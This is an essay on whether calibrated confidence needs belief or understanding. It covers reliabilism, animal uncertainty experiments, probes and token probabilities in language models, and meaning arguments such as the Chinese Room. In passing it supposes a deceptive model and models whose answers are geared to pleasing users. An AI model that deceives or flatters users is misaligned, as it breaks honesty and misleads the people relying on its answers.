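In 1973 the philosopher David Armstrong compared a person who knows something without inferring it to a good thermometer. The person's belief matches the fact as reliably as the thermometer's reading matches the temperature, and the person needn't be able to explain why. Reliabilists such as Alvin Goldman hold that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs.

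That standard has to change for degrees of confidence, because a confidence of 70% is neither true nor false. Frank Ramsey suggested a suitable one in 1926. He imagined someone who habitually judges yellow toadstools unwholesome, and said that this person's best degree of belief that a given yellow toadstool is unwholesome is the proportion of yellow toadstools that are. Jeff Dunn developed the idea in 2015 into an account of reliability based on calibration.

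Reliabilist theories imply that a believer's confidence can match the facts, and even be justified, without the believer having thought about truth. A forager could meet Ramsey's standard by trial and error. But so could a forager who gave every mushroom in the forest the same probability of being edible, if that probability matched the proportion that were, which is why calibration alone is a weak standard of justification. Reliabilist theories are also only about believers, so they don't imply that a barometer has beliefs.

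Animals that avoid hard questions are somewhere between the barometer and the person. In 1995 J. David Smith and colleagues trained a dolphin to press one paddle for a tone of 2,100 hertz and another for any lower tone. The dolphin could skip a trial by pressing a third paddle, and it did so mostly for tones just below 2,100 hertz, which were the hardest to classify. In 2001 Robert Hampton let rhesus monkeys take a memory test for a favourite food or decline it and get a less attractive food for certain. The monkeys did better on tests they had chosen to take than on tests they could not decline.

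Some researchers conclude that these animals represent their own uncertainty. Others, including the philosopher Peter Carruthers, think a weak belief about the tone or picture is enough to explain the behaviour, without any belief about that belief. Suppose a right answer is worth 1, a wrong one 0, and declining 0.7. The animal does best by declining whenever its chance of being right is below 70%. To do this, it needs an internal signal that rises with that chance, and it must learn from rewards how low the signal should be before it declines. It does not need to represent the signal as a degree of belief.

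Both sides agree that the animals' choices follow the chance of error to some extent, which is all a confidence score needs to do. The experiments don't show numerical calibration, since the animals only accept or decline.

### Does a language model have degrees of belief?

Even if calibration doesn't require beliefs, a language model might have them. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, defend three claims about this:

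- When researchers say that a model is 75% confident of something, they generally mean it literally, as a description of a mental state.
- It is plausible that models have such states, but the evidence is inconclusive.
- Even if models have them, the usual methods may not measure them.

Keeling and Street reject the view that researchers only want useful numbers and loosely call them "confidence", because many of these researchers say they want models to be honest about their internal states. A model's numbers can be useful even if the model isn't being honest. As Stephanie Lin and colleagues pointed out, a model could be calibrated by imitating a calibrated person.

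Keeling and Street argue that what a model can do may not show that it has degrees of confidence. If a model can find its way around an imaginary house described in text, degrees of confidence about where the rooms are might explain the ability, but patterns in language might explain it just as well. The success of probes at separating true statements from false ones is better evidence, but it doesn't show that the states they detect are beliefs. If a model had desires that happened to be stronger for true claims, a probe could use those to separate the statements. And a state that represents a claim as true needn't come in degrees.

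The problem with measurement is clearest for token probabilities, which are about words. Suppose someone asks a model whether the Moon's gravity causes the tides, and its first word has the following probabilities.

| First word | Probability |
|---|---|
| "Yes" | 50% |
| "Absolutely", "Sure" and other words for yes | 10% |
| "No" and other words for no | 15% |
| "Probably" | 12% |
| Anything else | 13% |

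If the model's confidence is the probability of "Yes", it is 50%. Adding the probabilities of the other words for yes makes it 60%. Dividing that by the total for yes and no makes it 60 ÷ 75 = 80%. Keeling and Street object to all three rules. Counting only "Yes" is arbitrary, and under the second rule the figures for yes and no don't add up to 100%. The third ignores "Probably", which also expresses an attitude to the claim, and there is no obvious way to combine a 12% chance of writing "Probably" with a 60% chance of saying yes. A different wording of the question would also change all the figures.

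Counting how often a model repeats an answer avoids some of these problems, and Keeling and Street think it could work if researchers sample from the model's unaltered probabilities. They see no established reason, though, why the share of samples that give an answer should equal the model's degree of belief in it. The theory of local loss optimality helps explain why that share often matches accuracy, but not why it should equal a degree of belief.

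Researchers can still test calibration. They can compute all three figures for a thousand questions and keep whichever best matches the share of correct answers. But a researcher who chooses the rule this way can't cite its calibration as evidence that the model's beliefs are calibrated.

### What calibration contributes to belief

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four criteria for calling an internal state belief-like. A state can meet each criterion to varying degrees. For each criterion, the table gives a calibrated score that would fail it.

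| Criterion | What it requires | A calibrated score that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Truths score high and falsehoods low, on claims the model should know | 65% for every claim |
| Coherence | Scores roughly obey the laws of probability and don't change with rewording | 90% for some claims and 40% for their negations |
| Uniformity | The same method reads the state in every subject | Scores that need a different probe for each subject |
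| Use | The model relies on the state to decide what to write | A probe on a state that has no effect on the output |

A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated even if its probabilities are incoherent. Suppose it rates 250 claims and their negations, 500 statements in all. For 100 of the claims, of which 90 are true, it gives 90% to the claim and 40% to its negation. For the other 150, it gives 40% to both. The 90% group then contains 100 statements, of which 90 are true. The 40% group contains the 100 negations from the first set, of which 10 are true, and 300 statements from the second, of which 150 are true. That makes 160 out of 400, or exactly 40%. Both groups are perfectly calibrated, although the probabilities for a claim and its negation always add up to 130% or 80% instead of 100%.

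Calibration alone therefore meets none of the four criteria in full. It contributes to accuracy, because Herrmann and Levinstein would judge degrees of belief by a proper scoring rule, and calibration is one part of such a score. They mention calibration only in a footnote, as a possible extra test using claims no model could know, such as whether the Milky Way has an even number of stars. Good calibration is also not necessary for belief, since overconfident people have beliefs too.

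The criterion of use is the furthest from calibration. Suppose a model recommends taking an umbrella in the rain, and researchers find a state that seems to mark "umbrellas keep people dry" as true. If they change the state to mark it as false and the model recommends a newspaper instead, that is evidence that the model was relying on that state. In general, though, it is hard to predict how changing a belief should affect a system's output without knowing the system's goal. An honest system and a deceptive one both do better with true beliefs, but they will write different things.

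Calibration may have a clearer role in deciding whether a model knows something. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) reviews philosophical definitions of knowledge, including the traditional one, justified true belief. It mentions a suggestion by Jiang and colleagues that a calibrated probability could supply the justification. But lotteries are a problem for this idea. Someone with one ticket out of a thousand can be 99.9% confident of losing and perfectly calibrated, yet many philosophers deny that this person knows the ticket will lose.

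### The case for internal representations

Goldstein and Levinstein think there is strong evidence that language models represent the world internally, but they leave open whether models have beliefs. Much of their case comes from a small model that learned the board game Othello only from lists of moves. A probe could predict the contents of each square from the model's hidden states with an error rate of 1.7%. When researchers edited those states to change a square, the model's next moves changed to fit the altered board.

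They also describe a 2024 experiment by Shai and colleagues that is closer to degrees of belief. Two coins illustrate the idea. The first lands heads 90% of the time and the second 10%. Someone picks a coin at random, tosses it, and gets heads. The chance that it is the first coin is now 90%, and the chance of heads on the next toss is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%. A system that predicts tosses only has to output the 82%, but it could calculate that by keeping track of the 90% chance that the first coin was picked.

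Shai and colleagues trained networks on sequences produced by more complicated hidden processes. The networks' internal states formed the geometric pattern expected if the networks tracked the correct probabilities for the process behind the sequence. These states also carried information about the future beyond the next symbol. This is evidence that learning to predict symbols can produce something like a degree of belief about their source. However, the processes were artificial and had exact rules, so the result may not extend to a chatbot's confidence about the tides.

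Whether such states are beliefs depends partly on what the system does with them. Interpretationists, including Davidson himself, hold that a system has beliefs if those beliefs best explain its behaviour. Representationalists also require internal states with the right content and role. Goldstein and Levinstein think instability is the most serious obstacle to attributing beliefs on either view, since a small change in a prompt can produce very different behaviour. One response is to treat each conversation as a separate agent with its own beliefs. Another is to hold that a model has stable beliefs but its answers don't always reflect them, for instance because the answers are geared towards pleasing the user.

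Researchers disagree about whether language models have beliefs. Millière and Buckner describe a range of positions. Some people consider talk of a model's beliefs a category error, while Cappelen and Dever argue that answering questions presupposes beliefs and intentions. David Chalmers takes a position in between, proposing to look for states that share some features of belief without assuming that models have minds like ours. A calibrated score is compatible with all these positions.

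### Do a model's outputs mean anything?

A second argument is that if a model's sentences don't mean anything, they can't be true or false, so it is hard to see how its confidence could match the share of them that are true.

The best-known version is John Searle's Chinese Room, from 1980. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rulebook. People pass in questions written in Chinese, and he follows the rules for matching and copying shapes until he has a reply to pass out. Chinese speakers find his replies excellent, but he understands none of them. Searle's argument is roughly this:

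1. A computer program manipulates symbols according to their form.
2. Manipulating symbols according to their form isn't enough for understanding what they mean.

Therefore running a program isn't enough for understanding.

The usual reply is that the man is only part of the system, and that the whole room might understand Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook and work outdoors, and would still not understand Chinese. People who accept the reply will deny that Searle has supported his second premise.

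Both positions are compatible with the room being calibrated. The rulebook could include a rule for writing a percentage after each reply, and those percentages could be calibrated whether or not anything in the room understood Chinese. If Searle is right, the room would then be calibrated without semantic understanding, which would count against the view that calibration requires understanding.

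Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made a related argument about language models in 2020. In their thought experiment, as Goldstein and Levinstein retell it, two people on separate islands exchange messages by undersea cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns the patterns in the messages so well that it can imitate one of the islanders, though it has never seen anything on the islands. When one islander invents a catapult and describes it, Bender and Koller expect the octopus not to know how to reply, because it has learned only how words go together.

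The octopus could still become calibrated about the islands' weather. Suppose one islander often writes that it will rain tomorrow, and the next day the islanders write whether it rained. The octopus can count how often the prediction comes true and, if that is 70% of the time, assign it a 70% probability. If the islanders report the weather honestly, that probability will be calibrated about rain, even if the word "rain" means nothing to the octopus.

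Goldstein and Levinstein aren't sure what the octopus can represent. They suggest that a clever enough octopus could form hypotheses about what produces the messages, as scientists do about things too small to see. They add that many current models are also trained on images, so an argument about text alone doesn't apply to them.

### If the outputs are meaningless

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, reach a similar conclusion by another route:

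1. A sentence has a meaning on a particular occasion only if its producer has certain intentions.
2. Language models don't have those intentions.

Therefore their outputs are meaningless.

To support the first premise, they imagine Sita saying "A bat is stuck in the window". If she means the animal but the object is a baseball bat, most people would judge her statement false, even if everyone else could see the baseball bat. What she said seems to depend on what she intended. They argue that the same is true of all words, since any string of sounds could have meant something else under other conventions.

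Their case for the second premise is weaker. They say that a model encodes "bat" in the same way whether the word refers to the animal or the baseball bat, so nothing inside the model could determine which is meant. The token does start with the same list of numbers in both cases, but later layers revise the list using the surrounding words, so the hidden states for "bat" can differ between a sentence about caves and one about baseball. This doesn't prove that a model has intentions, but it removes one reason to think it can't.

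Others reject the first premise. On a view that goes back to Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam, a name can refer through a chain of earlier uses. Someone who has read only one false sentence about the mathematician Peano can still use his name to say something false about him. Perhaps a model inherits reference from its training text in the same way. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that Kripke required speakers to intend to use the name as others had. Someone who names a pet aardvark "Napoleon" isn't using the name to refer to the emperor. According to Millière and Buckner, some defenders of inherited reference say that a model's design serves the same function as this intention, because it preserves patterns of past use, and others drop the requirement.

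Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that people can learn from a chatbot's outputs even if the outputs are meaningless. They compare an output to an ant's trail that happens to look like an English sentence. A passer-by can read the trail as if a competent speaker had written it, and so give it what they call "ersatz meaning". Readers do the same with a chatbot's answers, choosing the interpretation that is most likely to teach them something.

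The probabilities would then be about the claims that readers find in the outputs. Suppose a model answers each of 100 two-option questions with 80% confidence, and 80 of its answers are true when read as English. Someone using a dictionary that swapped the two options would find only 20 of them true and would call the same scores badly calibrated. Measuring calibration therefore requires an interpretation of the answers as well as the scores and the facts.

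A reader's interpretation is enough for calibration, provided the reader fixes it before seeing the results. A reader who was free to choose any meanings afterwards could make almost any scores look calibrated, by interpreting the sentences so that 80 of every 100 scored at 80% came out true. If the sentences are read as ordinary English, and this is settled in advance, a good match between scores and truth doesn't result from the reader's choice of meanings. If ants kept leaving trails that looked like percentages, and these matched the frequency of rain, we would look for a connection between the ants and the weather, even though the percentages would mean nothing to the ants.

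This also suggests an answer to a question that Hattiangadi and Schoubye leave open, which is why anyone should trust a model's answers if the model asserts nothing and its answers therefore aren't testimony. A record of good calibration can be a reason to trust the answers, at least on questions like those already checked, in the same way that a barometer's record is a reason to trust its readings.

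Whether a model's internal states are about the world is a separate issue. On many theories, a state is about whatever it has the function of tracking, and a system acquires functions through selection, by evolution or training. According to Millière and Buckner, next-token prediction seems on its face to select only for tracking patterns in text. Mollo and Millière argue that post-training can also select for tracking the world, because people reward factually accurate answers. Goldstein and Levinstein think text prediction alone could be enough, since tracking the world is a good way to predict what people write about it.

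If Mollo and Millière are right and text prediction isn't enough to give a model states about the world, base models would lack such states, even though their token probabilities are usually better calibrated than those of post-trained models. Post-training could give a model these states, but it often damages calibration. The same stage of training could therefore strengthen the case that a system understands meaning and worsen its calibration.

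### Borrowed understanding

A last argument accepts that a calibrated system may understand nothing, but says that it depends on people who do:

1. To become calibrated about whether claims are true, a system needs information about which claims are true.
2. That information comes from people who understood the claims.

Therefore the system's calibration depends on understanding, although the understanding may be in other people's heads.

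Much of this is correct for language models. People wrote most of the training text, compiled the answer keys and labelled the statements used to fit probes. Some researchers sample answers and use another model to check which ones agree, but that model was also trained on human writing. Block similarly credited the intelligence of his conversational lookup table to its programmers.

Errors in the labels limit how well a forecaster trained on them can be calibrated about truth. Suppose the people who label claims get one in five wrong at random, and the forecaster learns exactly how often they label each kind of claim true. Among claims with a 90% chance of being true, the share labelled true is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74%. The forecaster will give these claims a probability of 74%, which matches the labels but is 16 points too low for the truth. If the labellers understood nothing and guessed,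 it would give every claim 50%.

But the second premise isn't true of every calibrated system. The hedging forecaster needs data on whether it rained, which a wired rain gauge can supply. People built the gauge, but neither the forecaster nor anyone else has to understand a claim about rain to process each case. Likewise, a calculator can mark sums, and a computer can run a program's tests. By contrast, a probe fitted on labelled claims about history depends on people who could judge those claims. Both systems may lack understanding themselves, but only the probe's calibration is evidence that someone understood the subject.

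People also borrow beliefs and meanings from others. Most people who believe that the Moon causes the tides heard it from someone else and couldn't explain it. Putnam couldn't tell an elm from a beech, but said he could still talk about elms because other people can tell them apart. Millière and Buckner describe several accounts on which a model's words get their meaning in a similar way. One of them, by Lederman and Mahowald, treats models as a cultural technology, somewhat like a library or a photocopier, that passes on the meaning of what people wrote. Borrowing alone therefore can't show that a system lacks understanding, because by that standard people wouldn't understand most things either.

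Understanding matters more when conditions change. If a barometer's dial gives the percentage chance of rain and its owner moves to a drier place, someone or some other instrument has to check whether it rained before anyone can correct the percentages. No such instrument exists for claims about history or medicine, so checking them usually requires a person who understands them well enough to judge them.
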